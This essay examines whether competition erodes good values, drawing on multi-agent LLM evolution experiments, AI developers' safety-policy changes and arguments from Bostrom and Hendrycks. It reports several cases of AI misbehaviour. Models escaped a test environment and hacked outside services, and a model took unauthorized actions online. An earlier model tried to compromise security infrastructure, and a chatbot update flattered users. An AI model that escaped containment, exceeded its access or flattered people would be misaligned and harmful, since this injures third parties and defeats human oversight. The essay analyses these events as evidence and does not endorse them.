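Some researchers make survival the goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures foraging on a grid. Agents controlled by language models gathered energy and could use it to reproduce, which they did without instructions to do so. Most reproduced near the minimum of 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority saved up much more first. All the agents started with the same prompt, so these differences arose during the simulation.

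The study interprets this as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from human writing how living things usually behave, and they imitate that behavior when a prompt describes them as creatures with energy. Experiments differ in how strongly they encourage this imitation. *TerraLingua* (2026) tells agents how much energy and life they have left. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's food and health but offers no advice on strategy or cooperation. Its world also contains tokens that agents can trade or spend on costly signals. In Bostrom's discussion, such displays might preserve art and play.

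The argument about values depends on what offspring inherit. An agent that reproduces early may leave more descendants than one that saves, but we learn nothing from this about compassion or leisure unless some lineages care about them and others do not.

### Copying the winners

The experiments closest to the six-step argument let successful agents shape the next generation. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early example based on the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, a donor decides how much to give a partner, who receives double that amount. Everyone gains if all give generously, but each agent does best in the short run by keeping its units and accepting gifts. Partners never meet twice, but donors see what the recipient recently gave to someone else, so agents can benefit from their own generosity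 only through reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The game continues for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran their experiment five times with each of three models. Populations of GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five runs. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved and then crashed. Three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became cooperative. Those three began with average gifts of 50% to 54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations below some threshold slide into mutual selfishness, though five runs are too few to establish this. Letting agents give up resources to punish others helped the Claude populations. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer resources.

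Selection might not explain these changes, because in Price's equation a trait can also change when copies differ from their originals. Claude's newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o's newcomers often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two causes because they had no comparison population in which agents survived at random. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) adds that the game has a fixed end, so self-interested players have no stable reason to cooperate, and instead analyses an open-ended version in which public gossip can make generosity worthwhile.

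*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced another design, based on the repeated game of cooperating and cheating described earlier, with the same payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Models were instructed to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral when writing strategies for the game. Copies of some players then replaced others until all the players had the same attitude. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both biased towards cooperation.

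This finding held up in a repeat with newer models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four models from three companies with three styles of prompt. When cooperative, neutral and aggressive agents started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the third expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, but its predecessor GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game, so results for one version may be a poor guide to the next.

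Cooperation lost its advantage in harsher conditions. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran populations in which two thirds of the agents began as aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong. Such errors can make a cooperator look like a cheat and set off retaliation. Aggressive agents then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected by chance. Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategies also brought aggressive agents' earnings closer to those of cooperative agents in all four models.

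Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, obtained a much gloomier result with larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a selfish or a collective instruction. In each generation, every user looked at a random peer's earnings and sometimes adopted that peer's model and instruction. They ran each setting 100 times, with 2,000 generations per run.

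In one of their three games, every player either keeps one unit or pays it into a fund that doubles and is then shared equally. If n players take part and m of them pay in, a player who pays in receives

2m / n

and a player who keeps the unit receives 2m / n + 1. If everyone pays in, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. In a group of four, a player who pays in gets back half a unit of its own contribution, so paying in costs it 0.5. In a group of 64 it gets back only 1/32, so paying in costs about 0.97. The same good deed is therefore nearly twice as expensive in the larger group.

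In groups of 64, the share of users with the collective instruction fell to 11% in this game, and to 9% and 19% in the other two. Total earnings were only 4%, 23% and 15% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of four, the shares were 40%, 18% and 56%, and total earnings were 65%, 57% and 91% of the way to the best outcome. Small groups helped because some consisted entirely of cooperators, who did so well that others copied them.

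Selection was fairly weak in this simulation. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and the largest possible difference in earnings would have raised that chance to only 73%. Selfish instructions still became dominant over many generations, as one would expect when small advantages compound. However, the agents could not communicate, recognize one another or build reputations.

Zúñiga Bolívar considers the conflict between these results unresolved and suggests that group size or the method of selection may explain it. Retaliation seems likely to be part of the explanation. An agent with one partner can punish that partner for cheating, but in an anonymous group of 64 it can only stop contributing, which hurts both cooperators and cheaters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), cheaters took over by the second round when the rules set no explicit penalties,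 and sufficiently heavy penalties made everyone cooperate. The models in that study followed their assigned strategies every time, so the results reflect the game more than the models' values.

Deception did not win every contest. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines games in which agents submit programs and can read one another's code. It simulated a population split equally among three types of agent, all instructed to seek high payoffs. One type was told to do so cooperatively, another deceptively, and the third received no further instruction. In one of the games, the third type spread at the expense of both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

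*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) has the comparison population that the donor-game study lacked. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but the agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents never learned the payment rules or saw their results.

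Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, but fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Agents that worked through a problem wrote more and were more often right, so charging for tokens selected against accuracy. The surviving prompts told agents to give no reasoning, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The average agent at the end still wrote 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so the pressure to write less continued.

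In the comparison population, where agents disappeared at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. So copying errors probably did not cause the collapse. The experiment is a clear small-scale example of a good quality vanishing because nobody rewarded it, even though no agent planned or wanted that result. But accuracy did well in the other market, where somebody checked the answers. The agents also did not value accuracy for its own sake, the way people value friendship.

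### What an adequate test would need

A test of the full argument would need to run for many generations, with agents that differ in their values, pass them on and are put at a real disadvantage by keeping them. The main experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Experiment | What passes to successors | Differences in values | Cost of good conduct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Winning messages, through training | None at the start | Lost customers, votes or likes | One round of training |
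| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own revised instructions | None within a population | Lost contracts | One revision |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies | More or less generous strategies | Units given away | 10 generations |
| Willis and colleagues | A peer's model and instruction | Selfish or collective instruction | Earnings lost by cooperating | 2,000 generations |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Altered copies of successful prompts | Ways of working only | Tokens spent on reasoning | 25 rounds |

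Willis and colleagues come closest to testing this, but a word such as "altruistic" in a prompt is a poor substitute for a value, and their agents have no goals outside the game. A better experiment would give some agents a purpose that uses computing time, such as composing music or checking whether new copies suffer, and would let all agents buy more computing time with their earnings. It would also include agents that have the same purpose but can postpone it until the competition ends. Without them, an experiment cannot test Christiano's reply that patient agents grow as fast as power-maximizers.

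Good controls matter as much as realistic values. Pilgrim and colleagues show why a population without selection is a useful control. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also compares each of 12 models among competitors with the same model working alone, which helps separate the effects of rivalry from the model's existing habits. Researchers could also run the same population with and without binding agreements, to see whether the agents would use the agreements to protect what they value.

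How long an experiment must run depends on the size of the handicap. If two types start level, with the one-point gap in growth used earlier, the faster type holds about 56% of the total after 25 rounds. That is 11 agents out of 20, which could easily be luck. Even in the population without selection, only about 7 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round on average. After 500 rounds, the faster type would hold more than 99%. A short experiment that finds no change can therefore rule out only large handicaps.

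## How AI developers have behaved under competition

AI developers work under commercial pressure that experiments can only imitate. Their conduct is therefore evidence about one premise of the argument, that rivals drop commitments that make it harder to compete. In Critch's scenario, company boards cut back their oversight of automated executives to keep up with rivals. A pledge to stop training a model until it is safe is a similar commitment. It has little effect on a company until it applies, when keeping it may cause the company to fall behind.

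### A promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the policy matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

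Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, stated that if a model still in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of safeguards that Anthropic had defined in detail. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place and stopgap measures also failed, it would withdraw a released model, or delete one it could not protect from theft.

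The next major revision dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

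| Situation when safeguards are not ready | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the case for safety is strong or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No promise to delay |

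The exception in the last row was already in the 2025 policy, as a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without similar ones, on the reasoning that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. The change was therefore smaller than simply breaking a promise, but Anthropic no longer needs to invoke an exception to keep going.

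The second row will rarely apply, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model. With five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so about 33% of the time. Anthropic also promised a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though that effort would not necessarily include a delay.

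Anthropic kept or strengthened some commitments. It said it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it newly committed to publish a risk report every three to six months and to seek outside review in some cases. It had revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

### What competitors had to do with it

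Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore acting on a forecast, much like the state Bostrom imagined, which might cut its eudaemonic policies as soon as it expected to fall behind.

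Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision in a post, and rivalry was only part of one. First, it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company acting alone could easily meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

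A company with no rivals would also have been unable to build the safeguard, whatever it spent, but it could have waited years for a solution. Competition explains why Anthropic was unwilling to promise to wait. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators.

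A company that cared only about revenue could give the same explanation, so the explanation is weak evidence of motives. It resembles Christiano's reply to the pessimists, in which an agent with good aims copies its rivals to keep its influence. But safety, like pain relief, often cannot be postponed, because a model has to be safe when it runs. A developer that keeps its influence by running a model too early may cause the harm it wanted that influence to prevent.

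Competition also spread Anthropic's policy. In the months after its first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, well before laws in California and elsewhere began to require them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if competition wore away developers' values, although a framework demands little until models approach its thresholds. The ASL-3 safeguards were a more serious test because Anthropic had to put them into use in May 2025. It reports that it did so at reasonable cost.

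Overall, Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and dropped the promise that could have set it back most. That is fairly good evidence for the premise. An earlier change is weaker evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process a model's parameters. The company said the threats at that level did not require this protection, and it did not mention rivals.

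### An update that users liked

Companies can also lose a good quality without meaning to. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI relied on user approval both in training and in deciding to release an update that made ChatGPT more flattering. During training, it added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test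 for flattery that could block a release. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

El and Zou's experiments produced dishonesty in a similar way, by training on an audience's approval, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The case also weakens Cowen's hope that people will copy and recommend well-mannered AIs, since people may approve of answers that are bad for them.

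OpenAI's response supports Boudry and Friederich's picture of AIs as domesticated animals, because the company acted like a breeder removing a bad trait. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback, some of it from the same users whose approval had let the behaviour through, had shown that something was wrong. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

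But sudden changes are easier to catch than slow ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. An update that raised the figure to 31% at once would cause complaints. Twelve updates that each raised it by a tenth of its current value would reach the same figure, and each might go unnoticed.

It is unclear how much competition contributed. OpenAI's two accounts do not mention rivals, and a monopoly might also want users to rate its model's responses highly. The episode is better evidence that selecting for approval can change a model's character than that competition forces companies to select for approval.

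### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, an unreleased model, because early evidence suggested it might be able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time that a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

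OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new security requirements in place. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

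OpenAI says that the work brought "great cost and delays", and reports that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. A rival that did no monitoring could do 20% more of that work on the same hardware for as long as the difference lasted. The two-week pause, by contrast, was a single loss of about 4% of a year. As with the two investors, a recurring loss compounds, so whether companies keep monitoring will be a better test of the premise than whether they sometimes pause their work.

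Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had incidents while its models were being tested without their normal cyber safeguards, including one in which an outside firm's misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. Anthropic paused some of its AI work, including some training, and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by 1 September. In February, the company had given up its general pledge to pause, so a company without such a pledge may still stop when something goes wrong.

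OpenAI also kept some limits after its large run restarted. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to only a small group of testers at first. In an OpenAI test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Customers also want a model that keeps to its task, so some of this caution may help OpenAI commercially.

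These decisions are the best evidence against the premise, because a company that gave up every costly precaution under pressure would not have made them. But in each case something had already gone wrong, or a test had shown a specific danger. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers can expect lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, so stopping was partly in its own interest, and Boudry's airlines have the same incentive.

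The leading companies may also find restraint easier because they have time to spare. Alexander listed this kind of surplus among the things that limit competition, and in its appendix, Anthropic explicitly promises to delay only until it loses its lead. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much ground it lost to rivals while it paused.

It is also unclear whether one company's pause led another to follow. Anthropic paused because of how its own models behaved during tests. At the start of September, Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work and "neither is stopping".

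### Calls to slow down together

By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the August pauses. A commentator who posts as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the letter and suggested acting before the trouble starts next time.

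The request shows that the signatories see rivals as the obstacle. A company can stop its own training, as OpenAI did that summer, but it cannot make a rival stop. Kaplan also signed, which was consistent with what he told TIME in February, when he objected to stopping alone.

In its February policy, Anthropic had already described what it thought the industry needed. Outside bodies would decide which developers had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether the arguments were good enough. Countries would try to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Without waiting for others, Anthropic made a more modest promise that outside experts would review some of its risk reports and publish their criticism. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its safeguards developed. Neither promise limited how fast the company could develop AI.

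If the signatories mean what they say, each would prefer a world in which all slowed down, so their rivalry is the negative-sum kind that Carlsmith distinguishes from a contest with Locusts. But that preference is easy to state when a slowdown depends on a government that has been slow to act. Inviting outside reviewers is more convincing evidence of sincerity, provided the companies let them see enough to object.

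### Changing a policy and losing the race

Managers at these companies changed their minds, sometimes towards less caution and sometimes towards more. This differs from selection, which would require careless companies to outgrow careful ones. None of these companies disappeared or sold itself because it was too careful.

Price's equation separates selection, its first term, from change within each company, its second. Suppose that five developers of equal size each spend 10% of their computing power on safety. If one cuts its share to 5%, the industry's average falls to 9% through change within a company, although no company has grown or shrunk. If that company then grows until it has 60% of the industry's computing power, the average falls to 7% through selection, although no company has changed its policy. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was a change within a company, like the cut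 in this example, and the pauses were changes within companies in the opposite direction.

Managers can reverse a decision to be less cautious. Anthropic could restore its pledge next year if its rivals made similar ones, but nobody can restore a careful company that has gone bankrupt and lost its staff. Companies that believe caution would ruin them may also abandon it even if they are wrong. Anthropic, perhaps the developer best known for promising caution, has announced a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, which is some evidence against that belief. This does not show that it could have afforded a long pause, however, because investors were paying for a company that kept building.

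Selection might still act on policies instead of companies. Rivals adopted frameworks much like Anthropic's first one, and they could also copy Anthropic's weaker version without any company going out of business. With only a few developers that watch each other closely, it is hard to tell whether they are copying each other or reaching the same conclusion from the same facts.

Two years is also too short for much selection to show. If careless developers grew ten percentage points a year faster than careful ones and the two groups started with equal shares, the careless ones would hold about 55% of the industry after two years. A single successful product could easily shift the shares by more than those five points. A case of replacement would be a company that kept an expensive safeguard, lost customers and staff to a rival without one, and then closed or shrank to insignificance.

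Promises about safety are an imperfect proxy for the values that Bostrom feared losing. If a developer neglects security, its agents may attack strangers within weeks. Building agents that took no pleasure in anything would bring the developer no such consequence, and its customers would have no need to complain.

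## Coordination and regulation as remedies

If customers don't ask for agents that enjoy their lives, something other than customer demand has to protect such agents. The fifth step of the argument assumes that no law, agreement or ruler interrupts selection. Governments already restrict competition when they limit pollution or ban child labour, so they might also restrict it to protect these agents. Bostrom thinks people could control their own evolution, but only through a single authority for the whole world.

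### Changing which agents spread

Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make an agent deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. He considers two ways to preserve eudaemonic agents, those that keep consciousness and the activities that make life worthwhile. People could prevent other types from arising, or they could change conditions so that eudaemonic agents are the ones that spread.

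He thinks the first approach fails for two reasons. First, engineers could probably prevent random copying errors, but new types could also emerge as minds learn, gain abilities or combine modules in unpredictable ways. Preventing this might require a static society that banned experiment and reorganization, which he considers undesirable in itself. Second, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. The second reason is weaker for AGIs because developers choose which ones to build, though a single developer could still build the wrong kind.

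Bostrom prefers the second approach. He doesn't regard it as helping the weak, because a society's rules partly determine who counts as strong. Banning the outsourcing of mental work would give up the benefits of outsourcing, so he suggests taxing it and subsidizing eudaemonic agents. Other agents could continue to exist, and many would be useful. Only those that threatened to shrink the space available to eudaemonic agents would need to be restrained.

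A simple model shows how such a tax could work. Suppose single-minded agents grow by 10% per period and eudaemonic agents by 9%. A government takes a fraction τ of the single-minded agents' gains and divides it among the eudaemonic agents, who hold a share x of all resources. Both types grow equally fast when

0.10 × (1 − τ) = 0.09 + 0.10 × τ × (1 − x) / x

which simplifies to τ = 0.1x. A 5% tax therefore holds the eudaemonic share at one half. If the share fell below that, the same tax would give each eudaemonic agent a larger subsidy, and the share would recover.

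The whole economy in this example grows by 9.5% per period. If a neighbouring power with no eudaemonic agents starts level and grows by 10%, it holds about 91% of the two powers' combined resources after 500 periods. This illustrates Bostrom's main objection to local remedies. A power can control selection within its borders, but it still competes with other powers, and those that protect eudaemonic agents must eventually give up the policy or become marginal. A singleton avoids this because it has no rivals.

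The argument holds only if the protection slows growth and falling behind is dangerous. A power might avoid slowing its growth by saving its subsidies for later, as Christiano's patient agents would. If its borders were secure, it might also fall behind safely, since a small country can live well beside a large one.

### The detour through war

Even if nobody planned a singleton, eudaemonic agents might find safety by joining the winning side of a war on terms that permanently bound their allies. Bostrom calls this a detour because it leads to a singleton anyway. The victorious alliance would face no outside rival and would enforce basic laws on its members. It would also have to stop any faction from outgrowing the others and overturning the alliance's constitution, probably with taxes like those above and bans on the most dangerous types. Along the way, the agents would have spent resources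 on weapons, suffered casualties and lost trade, and they would have survived only if nobody used a doomsday weapon.

The detour through war depends on technology that lets agents commit themselves permanently. If they had it before the war, they could sign a binding treaty instead of fighting. This weakens the case for a singleton in the usual sense of a central government, although Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a treaty that its members could never leave.

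### How little a singleton could be

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widespread moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton must be able to solve its internal coordination problems, but it could leave its inhabitants' daily lives largely alone. It could even permit experiments, because it could still step in if one went badly.

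Distance makes enforcement harder. Bostrom suggests giving every space colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's core laws and to pass that desire on. Checks on new colonists would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection in each generation approached zero. It would have to fall quickly. If the chance is 1% in the first generation and halves in each later one, the total chance of defection never exceeds 2%. If it falls to a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on, defection is eventually certain, though it could take an enormous number of generations. Bostrom adds that a singleton could delay settlement until its controls were good enough.

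Bostrom thinks better surveillance or lie detection could make a singleton easier to create, and he points to a long historical trend towards larger political units. These are reasons to think a singleton is possible, but not that it would be kind.

### Tyranny and stagnation

Bostrom ends his paper by granting that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime. He therefore leaves open which policies people should promote now.

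Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, quotes Caplan on why a world tyranny might last. Its rulers would see no better way of life abroad, and their economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule that requires them to recognize dangerous changes. The paper also mentions Hanson's worry that a world government would decay without competitors, much as old firms and software do.

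Carlsmith shares the fear of stagnation. He compares a world that has shut down competition to one run by guilds and monopolies, which do their work badly and stop anyone else from trying. He also compares its rulers to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A ruler who keeps every rival set of values weak treats possible successors in much the same way, and some of them might have been better than the ruler. Carlsmith notes that people who call for more control tend to imagine the best version of it, though they may get a worse one.

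He is also unsure that such control would work, because selection operates inside organizations as well as between them. Even under a single world government, an official who loves a large budget for its own sake may well end up with a larger one than a colleague who only wants to do the job. The government would have to stop this kind of drift while still letting people learn and change their minds.

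A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested a narrower rule that would forbid only power-maximizers. This would preserve far more variety, and Carlsmith agreed that the problem gets easier if only a few kinds of values have a competitive edge. But an authority able to find and stop every power-maximizer could also enforce a much wider ban if its rulers changed their minds.

Whether to try for a singleton depends on how bad uncontrolled competition would be. Set the value of a well-run singleton at 1 and suppose that competition would leave a future worth 0.1, the guess in the essay on whether values and competition decouple. If a bad singleton were worth 0, trying for a singleton would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a good one exceeded 10%. If a bad one were worth −0.5 because it was full of suffering, the chance would have to exceed 40%. If competition would leave a future worth 0.8,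 as some optimists think, very few people would risk trying for a singleton.

### Three conditions that could stop competition

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

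Many practices survive today even though they seem to put a country at a disadvantage. For example, Assadi notes that many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. He attributes the survival of such practices to two conditions that may not last. People have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes so quickly that selection has little time to sort good institutions from bad ones before conditions change again. If growth and invention slowed, both protections would weaken.

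He identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition decides the outcome whenever all three are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the result is at least 21%. Assadi doesn't endorse any numbers. He concludes that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can dismiss the danger.

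That confidence may be easier to reach than it sounds. If each condition had a 63% chance of holding when the earlier ones had failed, all three would fail only about 5% of the time. The lower bound also assumes that competition decides everything when the conditions are absent. Christiano would dispute this, since he thinks patient agents could keep their values and still compete. But a world government only makes choice possible and doesn't guarantee it. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left to life on Earth.

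### Limits on copying and protection for property

A limit on copying would keep wages up, but other countries could easily undercut it. If two countries start with equal populations of software workers, and one lets its population grow by 5% a year while the other allows 10%, the second will have about 94% of the workers after 60 years. Inspectors might find computers easier to count than copies, since every copy needs hardware. But if better software doubled the number of copies a chip could run each year, a fixed stock of chips would support 1,024 times as many after ten years. The limit would have to cover every country with enough chips and tighten as software improved.

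Securing property rights requires less of governments. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Hanson, who compares life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the law protects their savings. If robots relied on the same law to keep peace among themselves, he thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time.

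The same law must cover both humans and AGIs if it is to protect humans. Many societies have protected citizens' property while taking land from outsiders, and AGIs could likewise keep strict rules for one another and none for humans. Retirees are also protected because workers expect to grow old themselves, a protection humans would lack because AGIs will never become human.

Competition between governments might strengthen the legal protection of human property. A government that confiscated wealth would gain once, then drive away investors who could move their money elsewhere. Human owners would benefit if AGI investors saw an attack on human property as a threat to their own. Property law would then protect what people already have, but it would not give them a share of what others reach first, a point Bostrom makes about unclaimed space.

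### Hendrycks's three interventions

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks proposes three groups of safeguards and expects each to have flaws. He compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes matter less when the slices are stacked.

The first group concerns objectives, the goals that training rewards. Because people disagree about ethics, he suggests that an AI could simulate a "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30% each, each theory's delegates would hold that share of the seats. The utilitarian delegates might otherwise replace humans and the Kantians would only spare them, but the two groups could agree to keep humans alive and happy.

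The second group of remedies concerns internal safety. Hendrycks describes an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions before an agent takes them. He also describes tools that inspect an AI's workings for dangerous plans. He warns that selection could favour AIs that deceive themselves. An AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass an honesty test.

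These two groups work on one AI at a time. A rival AI without a conscience has more options, so selection against conscience returns unless something forces all developers to install one. Hendrycks agrees that giving each AI good goals doesn't ensure a good overall result. Fishers who all want the fish to survive may still catch too many, because each boat's catch makes little difference.

The Swiss cheese comparison has a similar weakness. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous AIs and their failures are unrelated, one dangerous AI in 1,000 gets past all of them. If competition leads developers to neglect all three, so that each misses 30%, 27 in 1,000 get past.

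Hendrycks's third group is institutions, including an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's book about the power of the state. Cooperative AIs would band together to restrain any AI that sought to dominate, as groups of early humans united against bullies. This resembles Hall's mutual policing, but Hendrycks is more explicit about how it could fail. It would not work if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and the members might collude against humans. He suggests making the AIs' ability to spread depend on people, and gives the example of reef-building corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae make. He expects AIs to evolve out of this dependence eventually, because they would be more efficient without us. A Leviathan that worked worldwide would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and could also go wrong permanently.

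He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, which must pass inspection before entering service. Deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. Aviation rules mostly followed accidents, but he thinks AI rules should come before accidents happen.

An aviation regulator can ground any airline that flies in its country, but no regulator has that power over a foreign army. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect certain defeat in a war if they keep AIs under tight control, and who see a 10% chance of losing control of the AIs if they don't. They might well take that risk. If leaders took it in seven separate wars, the chance of losing control at least once would be about 52%. He therefore urges companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure.

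Hendrycks advises against building AIs that can suffer or deserve rights for the next several decades, so that people remain free to shut down unsafe ones. This conflicts with Bostrom's aims, because any AIs that displaced us during that time would probably be the unconscious kind he feared. The advice is therefore sensible only if it helps people stay in control, and would otherwise be disastrous.

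### Strong defence

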